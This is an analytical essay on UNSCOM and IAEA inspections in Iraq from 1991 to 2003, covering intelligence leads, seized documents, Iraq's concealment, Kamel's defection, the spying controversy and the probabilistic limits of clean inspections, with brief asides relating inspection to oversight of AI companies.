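Overhead images were best at catching movement. They showed that Iraq was hiding something and where it had taken it, but someone still had to get close enough to identify the object. The United States also gave inspectors maps drawn from secret satellite images, with American numbers on the buildings. Inspectors were not supposed to show these maps to the Iraqis but did almost immediately. The Iraqis then used the American numbers in their answers and later refused to say how these matched their own building numbers. Kelley recalls long and often unsuccessful efforts to work out which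 building an Iraqi document referred to.

Government intelligence was most useful on centrifuges. Western agencies had spent years following Iraq's purchases for that programme across Europe, so inspectors arrived with the serial numbers of particular machines to look for. There were far fewer purchases to trace for the calutrons because Iraq made nearly everything itself. Even the centrifuge intelligence was incomplete. Kelley writes that Western agencies did not know about the Al Furat centrifuge plant until Iraq declared it by mistake.

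Some tips were wrong. UNSCOM sent the tenth inspection to a state factory called SAAD-13 to look for an underground reactor, and the IAEA reported that a detailed search had found none. On another occasion, French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling intakes of a reactor said to lie under a housing complex, and found nothing. Such searches were expensive, but Iraq had already hidden Tarmiya, so inspectors had good reason to check for a second secret plant.

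The seized documents revealed the programme's purpose and organisation, which images could not show. The trunks from Al Niqabat held about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that PC-3 is now known to have produced. Inspectors could even locate the programme's sites from its safety department's reports, because the department had arranged firefighting for all of them.

Inspectors found most of the procurement records in the headquarters building. They collected tens of thousands of pages of telexes, brochures, tenders and orders, many in English because Iraq's purchasing network used it. These papers revealed the foreign companies and trade routes behind the centrifuge programme, and governments used what the Action Team learned to improve their export controls. Iraq also found the papers harder to explain away than a building or a magnet, because the supplier had usually kept a copy.

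Interviews worked best once inspectors knew enough to ask specific questions. Very close questioning during the July and August inspection produced a wealth of information, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA*. By then Iraq had admitted to the enrichment programme, so its engineers had less to deny. They still avoided naming suppliers of centrifuge equipment, and Iraq acknowledged at least one deliberate attempt to deceive the previous team.

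Former inspectors disagree more about environmental sampling, the collection of traces of material from surfaces, soil or water to detect nuclear work. In Kreger (2014), *IAEA Iraq Inspections*, an account of a panel discussion in Vienna, Baute says Iraq showed the method's power. Kelley thinks it added little. He was among the first inspectors to take soil samples around explosives test sites, and calls those samples useless because ordinary soil contains so much natural uranium. Contamination at the IAEA also produced false results, which led to false accusations against Iraq. He makes an exception for the regular sampling of Iraq's waterways, which began in 1992 and found no sign of secret plutonium production. Baute may be thinking of what the Agency later learned to do with the technique, since he and Dillon attribute the breakthroughs of 1991 to images, tips and documents in their paper.

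Iraqis became better at hiding documents and equipment as inspectors became better at finding them, according to *Lessons from UNSCOM/IAEA applicable to nuclear arms control*, a conference paper from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore.

### The price of haste

The inspections took far longer than planned. UNSCOM at first thought they might be over in 90 days. In PNNL's *Implementing Verification under UNSCR 687*, Baute recalls the Council's deadlines of 15 and 45 days and remarks that the true timescale was closer to 15 years. Dillon and Baute count thirty inspection campaigns between May 1991 and July 1997. Kelley roughly estimates that inspectors spent 3,000 person-days in the field from 1991 to 1995, not counting UNSCOM's support staff. That is about 600 a year, twelve times the ceiling INFCIRC/153 sets for routine inspection of a single reactor.

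Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate gave higher figures in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), counting 34 teams, 573 site inspections and 5,057 person-days up to July 1997, excluding long-term monitoring. The longer period explains at least part of the gap, though Iraq also had an interest in showing how much inspection it had put up with. Money was short throughout, and Dillon and Baute complain that UNSCOM's chairman spent too much time raising funds when he should have been running inspections.

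The inspectors expected their time in Iraq to be short, so they destroyed equipment and buildings quickly. They began breaking up enrichment equipment in October 1991 and blew up major nuclear buildings in April and May 1992. Kelley thinks they often did so too early. For example, they destroyed carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors before anyone had worked out how the Iraqi designs had developed. They also demolished buildings without learning what experiments had taken place inside or whether the experiments had succeeded. When inspectors later asked about one of these buildings, an Iraqi official replied that they must have known what it was, since they had blown it up. The inspectors also stopped keeping track of the wreckage, which then disappeared.

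Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is therefore to study evidence before destroying it. He accepts that the fear behind the haste was reasonable. If Iraq had thrown the inspectors out in 1992, leaving working centrifuge parts behind would have been worse than leaving questions unanswered. But inspectors did not always have to choose between the two. They could have cut up most of the rotors and taken a few out of the country, which might have preserved some of the lost history.

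Kelley's second lesson is that inspectors who give up a right under their mandate will struggle to get it back. His main example is the special inspection, which the IAEA has used so rarely that he considers the right forfeited in practice. He also cites Libya in 2004, where the Agency dropped missile factories from its visits because they held no nuclear material, although their equipment could have served a weapons programme. The Action Team mostly avoided this mistake in 1991. If it had accepted the refusal at the barracks in June, Iraq would have had good reason to think it could keep inspectors out of any army site.

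### Whose success was it?

In her history of the inspections, Harrer gives the IAEA much of the credit. She worked from the Agency's daily field reports and, according to Hymans's review, argues that its patient and polite inspectors got more and better information from Iraqi scientists than UNSCOM did with its aggressive searches for chemical and biological weapons. At the Vienna panel, Blix praised her for correcting a story told mostly from UNSCOM's side, and said that the inspectors had ended up with a complete understanding of Iraq's programme.

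Kelley gives a different account, in which the Americans on the early teams came almost entirely from intelligence units at the US Department of Energy's laboratories and often worked independently of the IAEA's own staff. At a briefing centre in Bahrain, some received detailed instructions about what to look for. About 90% of the inspectors on the September raids were American. From 1991 on, one of the Action Team's two deputy leaders was always an American, and from 1992 that deputy came from a US nuclear weapons or energy laboratory. Kelley complains that outsiders' histories, such as Harrer's book, leave this out. He thinks the Action Team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants by itself. This dependence on one government later contributed to the accusation that the inspections were a cover for spying.

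Blix and Kelley each have a stake in the answer, since Blix ran the IAEA and Kelley was one of the American deputies. Kelley's case is stronger for the discoveries of 1991, because governments supplied the leads to the barracks and the Baghdad offices, and inspectors seized the most valuable documents in a confrontational raid. Yet American intelligence had missed the calutrons before the war, and the first IAEA team's photographs of Tarmiya helped the veterans recognise them. Harrer's argument better fits the following years, when inspectors mostly checked thousands of pages against equipment, material and the memories of Iraqi engineers.

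## What did Iraq still hide until 1995, and how did it come out?

By early 1995, inspectors had spent almost four years in Iraq with the right to go anywhere and demand any document, but Iraq was still hiding some of its most important work. Dillon and Baute describe two nuclear "grey areas": how far Iraq had got in designing a weapon, and where it had developed its centrifuges. Iraq said it had developed them at Tuwaitha, but the evidence was contradictory. Iraq was also hiding its entire offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted only that ten people had done basic military research at Salman Pak from 1986 to 1990 and had written ten papers on three kinds of bacteria.

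Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that despite the inspectors' broad access, surprise visits after 1992 repeatedly turned up nothing, partly because Iraqi agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices and monitored their radios. Iraq also insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights to distant sites, so that it could stand down its air defences. Its officials filmed interviews with plant workers, who were then less willing to speak freely.

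Iraq had also continued, as in 1991, to admit each omission only after inspectors had proved it, a pattern Tucker calls "cheat and retreat". Its declarations grew more like Western intelligence assessments over time, so a match between the two was poor evidence that either was complete, and the UN agencies stopped telling Iraq everything they knew.

### The missing growth medium

Producing bacteria in bulk for weapons requires growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which they multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM reviewed its biological evidence in autumn 1994 and tried to draw up a material balance for the medium and equipment Iraq had acquired. Iraq's records were unreliable, so UNSCOM needed the sellers' records and in December asked several governments for help. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that Israel supplied papers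 on a British company's sale of 10 tons of medium.

UNSCOM (1995) reported in April that a state purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, and that inspectors had found about 22 tonnes of it still in storage.

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes missing

More than 40% of the medium was missing, far too much for measurement error, so Iraq had to find another explanation.

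Iraq said that the medium was for hospitals, and that the buyers had made a one-off mistake over the quantity and packaging. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospital laboratories normally buy packs of 1 kg or less because it spoils quickly once opened. The drums held types suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin, not the types that hospitals used most. UNSCOM also had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which contradicted Iraq's claim of a one-off mistake. The Health Ministry had gone on ordering its usual small amounts, including kilograms of two media that the purchasing body had bought by the ton a few months earlier.

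Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed the drums and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, Iraq had sent none to places that had no riots, such as the Baghdad region. It also hadn't sent the hospitals any replacements, though it still had large stocks in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

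The shortfall could not show what Iraq had done with the medium, so UNSCOM also looked at equipment and buildings. Iraq had bought a spray dryer, supposedly to make a biological pesticide. The dryer could produce particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which stay in the air and reach deep into the lungs but do not settle on crops. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains well suited to weapons, though Iraq denied this. Iraq had built its Al Hakam plant, supposedly for animal feed, in great secrecy and had lied on an import form about where one of the plant's fermenters would go. The plant's original design included costly air filters of the kind used for work with infectious agents.

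But Tucker writes that many inspectors doubted Al Hakam could have produced biological weapons, because it lacked the containment that a Western plant would have needed to protect its workers. They had assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as carefully. By April 1995, UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the plant, but they could not show what had happened there in 1990.

Iraq wanted sanctions lifted, but unanswered questions about its biological programme stood in the way. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what followed. In May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to deal with biology if the inspectors first declared the other weapons files closed. They had not done so by 1 July, when Iraq admitted orally that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting the agents into weapons. UNSCOM strongly suspected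 that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its written draft to account for the missing growth medium. Inspectors advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but it did so on 4 August.

### Kamel's defection and the chicken farm

Three days later, General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister who had controlled Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq had been threatening to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week of Kamel's departure, Iraq withdrew the threat and invited UNSCOM and the IAEA back to Baghdad. It now claimed that Kamel had hidden information from inspectors without telling the rest of the leadership. Dillon and Baute call this an "unlikely premise", which the IAEA left unchallenged to keep the information coming.

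On 17 August, Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted thirteen days earlier and admitted to having filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August, Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, complained publicly that he had received no documents supporting the new claims. As Ekéus was preparing to leave, an Iraqi minister asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that the minister said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and banned weapons components. Most of the papers were about the nuclear programme.

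Iraq had always said it destroyed all such documents in 1991. It now admitted that in the summer of that year a "high authority" had ordered the heads of weapons sites to pack up the important ones and hand them to the security services.

The papers, and what Iraq said in the weeks around their discovery, changed the picture of every programme.

| Programme | Iraq's position in early August 1995 | What came out by October |
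|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Research only, with no decision to build a bomb; centrifuges developed at Tuwaitha | A plan for an arsenal, more advanced weapon design, and a centrifuge centre at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad |
| Biological | Two agents produced, none put into weapons | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin (a fungal poison) and deployed in January 1991 |
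| Chemical | Laboratory-scale work on the nerve agent VX, abandoned in 1988 | VX work from 1985 to the end of 1990, on an industrial scale in UNSCOM's judgement |
| Missiles | No tests with chemical warheads and no work on advanced engines | Home-made engines of the Scud type, three flight tests of chemical warheads, and designs with ranges of up to 3,000 km |

Iraq acknowledged the scale of its VX programme only after inspectors confronted it with evidence from the farm. The boxes contained nothing from the headquarters of the military industries or from the Defence Ministry's archives, and UNSCOM believed that Iraq was holding back more information on production and foreign suppliers.

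### From 74 pages to more than 2,000

Dillon and Baute count 74 pages in Iraq's "full, final and complete" nuclear declaration of 1992. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) gives 72. It also notes that Iraq had never meant the document to stand alone, since it had already told inspectors a good deal in person. After August 1995, the IAEA rejected the old declaration and demanded a proper written account. Iraq delivered a six-volume draft of more than a thousand pages on 1 March 1996.

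Inspectors then spent several weeks between May and July questioning Iraqi staff about contradictions in the draft and asking for supporting documents. They brought in outside experts who knew the programme from earlier inspections. Iraq had rewritten all but one of the volumes by late June, but the discussions continued. They lasted about two years in all, by which time the declaration and its appendices came to more than 2,000 pages.

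This long document was valuable largely because inspectors could check it. The reports seized in Baghdad in 1991, the farm papers and later deliveries together made up an almost complete set of the nuclear programme's technical reports. The later deliveries included an optical disc that appeared to hold all the programme's reports on weapon design. From these, the IAEA learned that Iraq had made significant progress on an implosion device, although its 1988 design was much too heavy for a missile. The Agency estimated that Iraq could not have had a bomb made with its own HEU before late 1992.

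Some of Iraq's answers never became convincing. Iraq kept insisting that it had produced no engineering drawings of a weapon and no realistic model of one. The Action Team eventually stopped pursuing the question because it had decided to assume that Iraq knew how to build a bomb. This was a sensible way to handle a claim that nobody could check, since inspectors would have to guard against the same things even if the denial was false.

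### How much did the defection add?

Kamel himself told the inspectors less than one might expect. Ekéus and two colleagues met him in Amman on 22 August, two days after the visit to the farm. According to UNSCOM's record of the interview, *Note for the File* (1995), he confirmed that the centrifuge work was at Rashdiya and said that officials had named Tuwaitha "to divert attention". He agreed that there had been 25 biological missile warheads, but only after Ekéus suggested the number. He denied that there had been a crash programme in 1990, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it. Dillon and Baute write that he "added little" on nuclear matters.

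Kamel's departure mattered more than his testimony, because Iraq made most of its main admissions before the inspectors had spoken to him. Iraq had been matching its admissions to what inspectors knew. After he left, it could no longer tell what they were about to learn, a position no inspection since 1991 had put it in. It had to assume that he would reveal everything, so it made sense to disclose first and blame him for the concealment.

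UNSCOM's record before August 1995 was mixed. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a UN summary of its June report, the Commission thought it understood the extent of Iraq's past missile and chemical programmes. The disclosures about VX and home-made engines soon proved it wrong on both. In biology, however, it had caught Iraq lying well before Kamel left. In February 1995 The Spokesman-Review (1995) reported on the suspicious growth medium and quoted UN officials who called Iraq's excuses "a joke". Inspection mainly led to Iraq's July admission that the biological programme was offensive, but the filled bombs and warheads became known only after the defection.

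Tucker also suggests that inspection may have helped cause the defection, because being caught in obvious lies created tensions within the regime, but he offers no direct evidence for this. There is better evidence that earlier inspections helped the UN judge what it received afterwards. For example, when Iraq declared that it had filled certain munitions with biological agents, UNSCOM could see that Iraq had previously listed the same munitions as chemical weapons, so its chemical account was no longer consistent. In December, UNSCOM (1995) judged Iraq's latest declarations "not close to meeting" its requirements.

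Some discoveries came without a defector's help. In November 1995, the IAEA traced a machine for winding carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors to Jordan, where it had sat since July 1991 on its way from Switzerland to Iraq. The investigation had begun in May 1994 with information from open sources.

Inspectors cannot count on a minister defecting. Kamel went back to Iraq in 1996 and, according to the BBC, the regime murdered him almost immediately, which would have discouraged others. Governments can make it safer for insiders to talk, as some now try to do for employees of AI companies.

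### Weapons destroyed without records

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons, although the ceasefire required it to let inspectors supervise their destruction. It told UNSCOM only in March 1992, and it used the destruction to hide other things. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 long-range missiles when it had destroyed 83. UNSCOM concluded that overstating the number by six helped Iraq conceal undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. After that, inspectors had to re-examine everything Iraq had said it destroyed.

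The biological weapons were the hardest to account for. Iraq said that the order to destroy them was given orally in May or June 1991, and none of its representatives could remember the date. By its account, workers added chemicals to the filled bombs, blew them up, burned them and buried the remains. It said they also treated the bulk agent at Al Hakam with chemicals, poured it into a septic tank and later dumped it at the site. In August 1995 Iraq showed inspectors where it said it had destroyed the missile warheads, but it then changed its story and could no longer identify the place with any certainty.

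Kamel told the inspectors in Amman that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons. One of them, Nikita Smidovich, replied that the inspectors had found no traces of the destruction. Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed all its missiles but kept blueprints, production moulds and two launchers. In early 2003, when Newsweek published his claims that the weapons had been destroyed, a CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!. Searches after the invasion that year showed that Kamel had been largely right.

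In 1995 nobody outside Iraq could have established this. Inspectors who found no anthrax at a site would have seen the same thing whether Iraq had destroyed it or moved it. Iraq's own figures for anthrax more or less balanced:

8,500 litres produced − 6,500 litres put into munitions − 2,000 litres destroyed in bulk = 0

But UNSCOM could not confirm any of the three quantities. UNSCOM (1999) declined to present a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side". By then Iraq had been making false declarations for eight years, and it could offer little evidence that it had poured away the anthrax beyond a dumping site and its officials' memories.

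## Why did the inspections end, and had Iraq disarmed?

The papers from the chicken farm convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's most senior leaders had directed the concealment, so from 1996 it investigated the concealment as well as the weapons. Much of what is known about Iraq's side of the dispute comes from the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion and questioned captured officials. According to the group, UNSCOM began planning inspections to find documents rather than weapons, and sent teams to buildings linked to people close to Saddam Hussein.

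The units that had hidden the farm papers, the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, also protected Saddam, so an inspector looking for weapons files and a spy looking for Saddam would have wanted to enter many of the same buildings. Special Security officers also had orders to keep war plans, staff lists and papers about Saddam's family away from inspectors, and they took these papers home until a visit was over. This looked the same as hiding a weapons programme to an inspector waiting at the gate.

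### The confrontations of 1997 and 1998

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, replaced Ekéus as UNSCOM's chairman on 1 July 1997. Relations seemed to improve at first, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. But in October Butler reported that Iraq's latest "full, final and complete" account was incomplete and contained significant inaccuracies. That autumn Iraq banned American inspectors and threatened to shoot down UNSCOM's U-2 surveillance aircraft.

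The crisis stopped the IAEA's monitoring for about three weeks. When its inspectors returned, they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days. Because they had good records from before the break, they could establish that Iraq had put back all the equipment it had moved. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's new Director General, concluded that Iraq was very unlikely to have done banned nuclear work during the gap, according to the United Nations' *IAEA calls it 'highly unlikely' that Iraq engaged in proscribed activities* (1997).

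The next dispute was over eight "presidential sites". *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips, 2002), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes them as compounds of up to ten square miles with as many as 700 buildings. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and negotiated access, on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors and Iraq received advance notice. A group that included 15 IAEA experts toured the sites that spring, mainly to collect baseline data for later visits, and saw no immediate sign of banned equipment. Phillips objects that Iraq could use the notice to move anything it was hiding, and a clean result from an announced visit is indeed weak evidence.

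Two discoveries that summer destroyed the remaining trust. Iraq had always denied putting the nerve agent VX into weapons, but laboratories working for UNSCOM found traces of its breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads. American tests confirmed the result, while French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq claimed that someone had tampered with the samples sent to the United States. "We lost faith with UNSCOM after VX," Amir al-Sa'adi, an adviser to Saddam, later told the Iraq Survey Group.

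Then, on 18 July, inspectors at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a paper on how many chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. UNSCOM wanted the figures for its material balance, since it didn't need to look for munitions Iraq had already fired. Iraqi officials agreed to provide a copy, then changed their minds and snatched the paper from the chief inspector's hands. One of them later said this was partly because they feared Iran would use it to claim compensation for its dead. The officer responsible went to prison for not hiding the paper during the more than an hour that inspectors had waited outside. Saddam then ordered a committee to purge Iraq's military factories of records about past weapons programmes, which got rid of evidence that might have helped Iraq prove it had disarmed.

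In early August Tariq Aziz demanded that Butler certify Iraq as disarmed. Butler refused, and on 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation. It told the IAEA that inspectors could continue monitoring the sites Iraq routinely declared, but could go elsewhere only to take environmental samples or survey radiation. The Agency warned the Security Council that this would provide much less assurance. Apart from the sampling, Iraq was offering something close to the safeguards of the 1980s.

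On 31 October Iraq halted UNSCOM's monitoring as well. It backed down two weeks later under threat of American air strikes, but on 15 December Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress. He withdrew the inspectors for their safety, as the American media watchdog FAIR points out, though newspapers have often written that Iraq expelled them. American and British forces then bombed Iraq for four days in an operation called Desert Fox. Afterwards Iraq refused to let the inspectors back.

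### Did American intelligence use UNSCOM?

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and there was some truth in the charge from the start. Ekéus told Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, that the American leaders of a 1991 inspection had reported their findings directly to Washington. He said he had objected strongly and stopped it.

UNSCOM's leaders did approve some eavesdropping. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors secretly installed equipment to pick up the coded radio traffic of Saddam's closest security forces and learn how they organised the concealment. By 1998, an American device was sending intercepted messages by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of them back (The Irish Times, *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, citing the Wall Street Journal). An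 American agency therefore chose which of these messages UNSCOM would see.

When newspapers disclosed this in January 1999, American officials replied that UNSCOM had asked for the help. They also argued, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, that Iraq was to blame for any extra intelligence they gained, because the same Iraqi organisations guarded both its weapons and its regime. Butler replied, "Are we spies? Absolutely not," according to a Boston Globe report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

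In March Gellman revealed a different operation, which he said UNSCOM had neither authorised nor benefited from. From March 1996, radio relay stations carried pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras at distant sites. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. US officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit international arms control and accepted it. The CIA told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the operation, but nobody told Ekéus or Butler.

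Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. Butler, according to close associates, said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". The CIA, Pentagon, White House and State Department declined to repeat the government's earlier denials. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did had supported UNSCOM but, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, would not comment on whether information had been kept from UNSCOM. Governments often refuse to discuss intelligence, so these refusals don't prove Gellman right, but they make his account more credible.

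According to The Intercept, the US Air Force later confirmed that it had also used UNSCOM's data to choose targets for Desert Fox, many of them unrelated to banned weapons. President Clinton justified the bombing partly on the grounds that Iraq had kept inspectors out of the ruling party's headquarters. The CIA later learned that Saddam had been inside and did not want the inspectors to know where he was.

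In 1999 a UN panel advised that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM had borrowed experts from governments because few other people had the necessary skills. A body that inspects AI companies could face a similar problem, since many people with the right skills work for those companies' rivals.

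### How sanctions affected Iraq's choices

By early 1997 Iraq's failure to meet the ceasefire terms had cost it more than $100 billion in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). The loss gave Iraq a powerful reason to have no weapons that inspectors could find, but did less to encourage openness. Iraq disclosed more than ever before after the farm papers came out, and this led to more aggressive inspections. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with more scrutiny and longer sanctions.

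Iraq also had little to gain from partial compliance. The United States and Britain, either of which could veto lifting sanctions, insisted that Iraq disarm fully first. Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. Iraq could therefore hope to gain more by dividing the Council than by satisfying Butler.

The UN's oil-for-food programme made this strategy easier by letting Iraq sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. By 1998 it was bringing in about $5 billion a year. Because the programme helped feed Iraqis, the UN could hardly have withheld it just to keep up the pressure.

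### The IAEA's "no indications"

The nuclear investigation came closest to a conclusion. In the IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997), Blix told the Security Council there were "no indications" that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons-usable material. The IAEA had accounted for all of Iraq's reactor fuel, including the HEU meant for the crash programme, and removed it from the country. It had found no significant discrepancies in Iraq's latest declaration, and its investigation of the old programme had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

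The same report, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes at length, also warns that the Agency could give "no absolute assurances" that Iraq's declaration was complete. Some uncertainty would remain after any search of a whole country for things that are easy to hide. How much uncertainty to accept was "a policy judgement", and so a matter for governments.

In August 1998 the IAEA listed what it might miss: centrifuge parts, copies of weapons documents, design studies on a computer, and even a small centrifuge cascade. If Iraq bought weapons-usable material abroad, monitoring inside the country might not reveal it. Iraq had also produced no documents to prove that it had abandoned the programme. These caveats were consistent with the main finding, because a plant like Tarmiya needs large buildings, a huge power supply and a big staff, while a set of drawings is easy to hide. After hundreds of clean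 inspections, it was reasonable to rule out another Tarmiya, but not the survival of drawings.

### Why three clean inspections may be no better than one

The formula used earlier for one clean inspection can be extended to several. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden plant, and that each round of inspection has a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. The chance that three rounds would all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. After three clean rounds, the probability that the plant exists is therefore

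(0.5 × 0.064) / (0.5 × 0.064 + 0.5) ≈ 6%.

This holds only if the rounds are independent, so that each has a 60% chance of finding a plant the others missed. Suppose instead that the inspectors visit the same list of sites every time, and there is a 60% chance that the plant is on the list. They will find it in the first round if it is listed, and otherwise they will never find it.

| Clean rounds | Chance of a hidden plant if rounds are independent | Chance if every round uses the same list |
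|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% |

Routine safeguards at Tuwaitha in the 1980s resembled the right-hand column. By 1998 the IAEA had made its checks much more independent. In the year to that August it carried out 473 monitoring inspections, 66 of them at places it had never inspected before. It also sampled rivers and flew radiation detectors over the country, which could detect plants that no one had listed.

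The starting probability matters too. A government that began 90% sure of a hidden plant would still put the chance at about 37% after three independent rounds of inspection found nothing. Years of false Iraqi declarations had given governments good reason to start with a high estimate.

### The inspectors return, 2002–03

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and soon put Blix in charge. Iraq kept the new commission out for almost three years. During that time the IAEA's only work in Iraq was an annual check on uranium it had left there under seal. In November 2002, with war threatening, the Council adopted resolution 1441, which demanded immediate access to every site. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

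By late January, the IAEA had carried out 139 inspections at 106 sites. It had used satellite images to pick sites where Iraq had constructed or altered buildings since 1998, and had visited eight sites where governments suspected nuclear work. It found no sign of nuclear activity. At most of the sites it had picked, equipment and laboratories had deteriorated so badly that restarting would have required substantial renovation. Inspectors did find about 2,000 pages, mostly on lasers and laser enrichment, in the home of a former nuclear employee. The papers added little to what the Agency knew, but it had said it might miss this kind of thing.

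The IAEA also checked specific American and British claims. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, the agency showed that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forged, and that aluminium tubes supposedly meant for centrifuges were for small rockets. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that there was no "evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

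UNMOVIC's task was harder because it inherited UNSCOM's unfinished accounts. It compiled its list of unresolved issues partly from the material balances that UNSCOM published in January 1999, with a warning that many of the figures depended on accepting Iraq's basic declarations. A gap in the accounts could therefore mean a hidden weapon or just a mistake in Iraq's paperwork.

UNMOVIC found no evidence of chemical or biological weapons, according to The Conversation, but it did find a missile violation. The UN had limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 km, and in February it banned the Al Samud II and ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq began doing so in early March, but the inspectors had to leave before the work was finished, and the invasion followed.

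### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group had access that inspectors had never had, including to Iraq's leaders, who were in custody. David Kay, the former IAEA inspector, led its search until Duelfer took over in 2004. The group published its main findings that year in *Regime Strategic Intent* and its accompanying chapters.

| Programme | The group's judgement | What it also found or could not settle |
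|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991, with no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it | Two cases of enrichment scientists keeping documents and technology |
| Chemical | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, with no credible sign of later production | A few old munitions, and undeclared intelligence-service laboratories that tested poisons |
| Biological | Weapons destroyed in 1991–92, programme abandoned in late 1995 | No proof of complete destruction, and some bacterial seed stocks kept until 2003 |
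| Missiles | No evidence that Iraq kept Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Plans or designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km |

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. He had no written plan, and the evidence came largely from aides describing what they had heard him say or assumed he wanted. Many were in custody and feared prosecution, so they had reason to blame him. The findings about the weapons themselves are firmer, because site visits and captured documents supported them. But according to the Iraq Inquiry, Duelfer would not rule out a small possibility that some weapons remained. Iraq had destroyed so much without records that even an occupying power could not fully account for it.

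### Was inspection too weak, or did it work?

In October 2002, a month before the inspectors returned, Phillips argued that a flawed inspection regime was "worse than none at all" because it created a false sense of security. He cited a panel of former inspectors who thought that only about half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had truly surprised Iraq. He expected UNMOVIC to do worse, since it would have fewer Western experts and no direct access to governments' intelligence. Phillips wrote that Saddam valued his weapons above oil revenue, so he would accept serious inspection only if the alternative was a war that would destroy his regime.

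Phillips was right that Iraq obstructed the inspectors and that military threats were useful. Threats had forced Iraq to back down in November 1998, and they helped get the inspectors back into the country in 2002. But he took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group later found other motives for much of it. The group also found that Saddam's main goal had been to end sanctions, and that rebuilding his weapons came second.

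Others think that inspection succeeded and governments ignored the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* quotes Jim Walsh, a Harvard security expert, as saying that inspections "worked as well as you would have wanted them to work". The strongest evidence for this is how Iraq responded. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam ordered the secret destruction of weapons in July 1991 because the first inspections had been unexpectedly thorough. After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraq sped up its missile work and increased its missile-related purchases, which suggests that monitoring had been holding both back.

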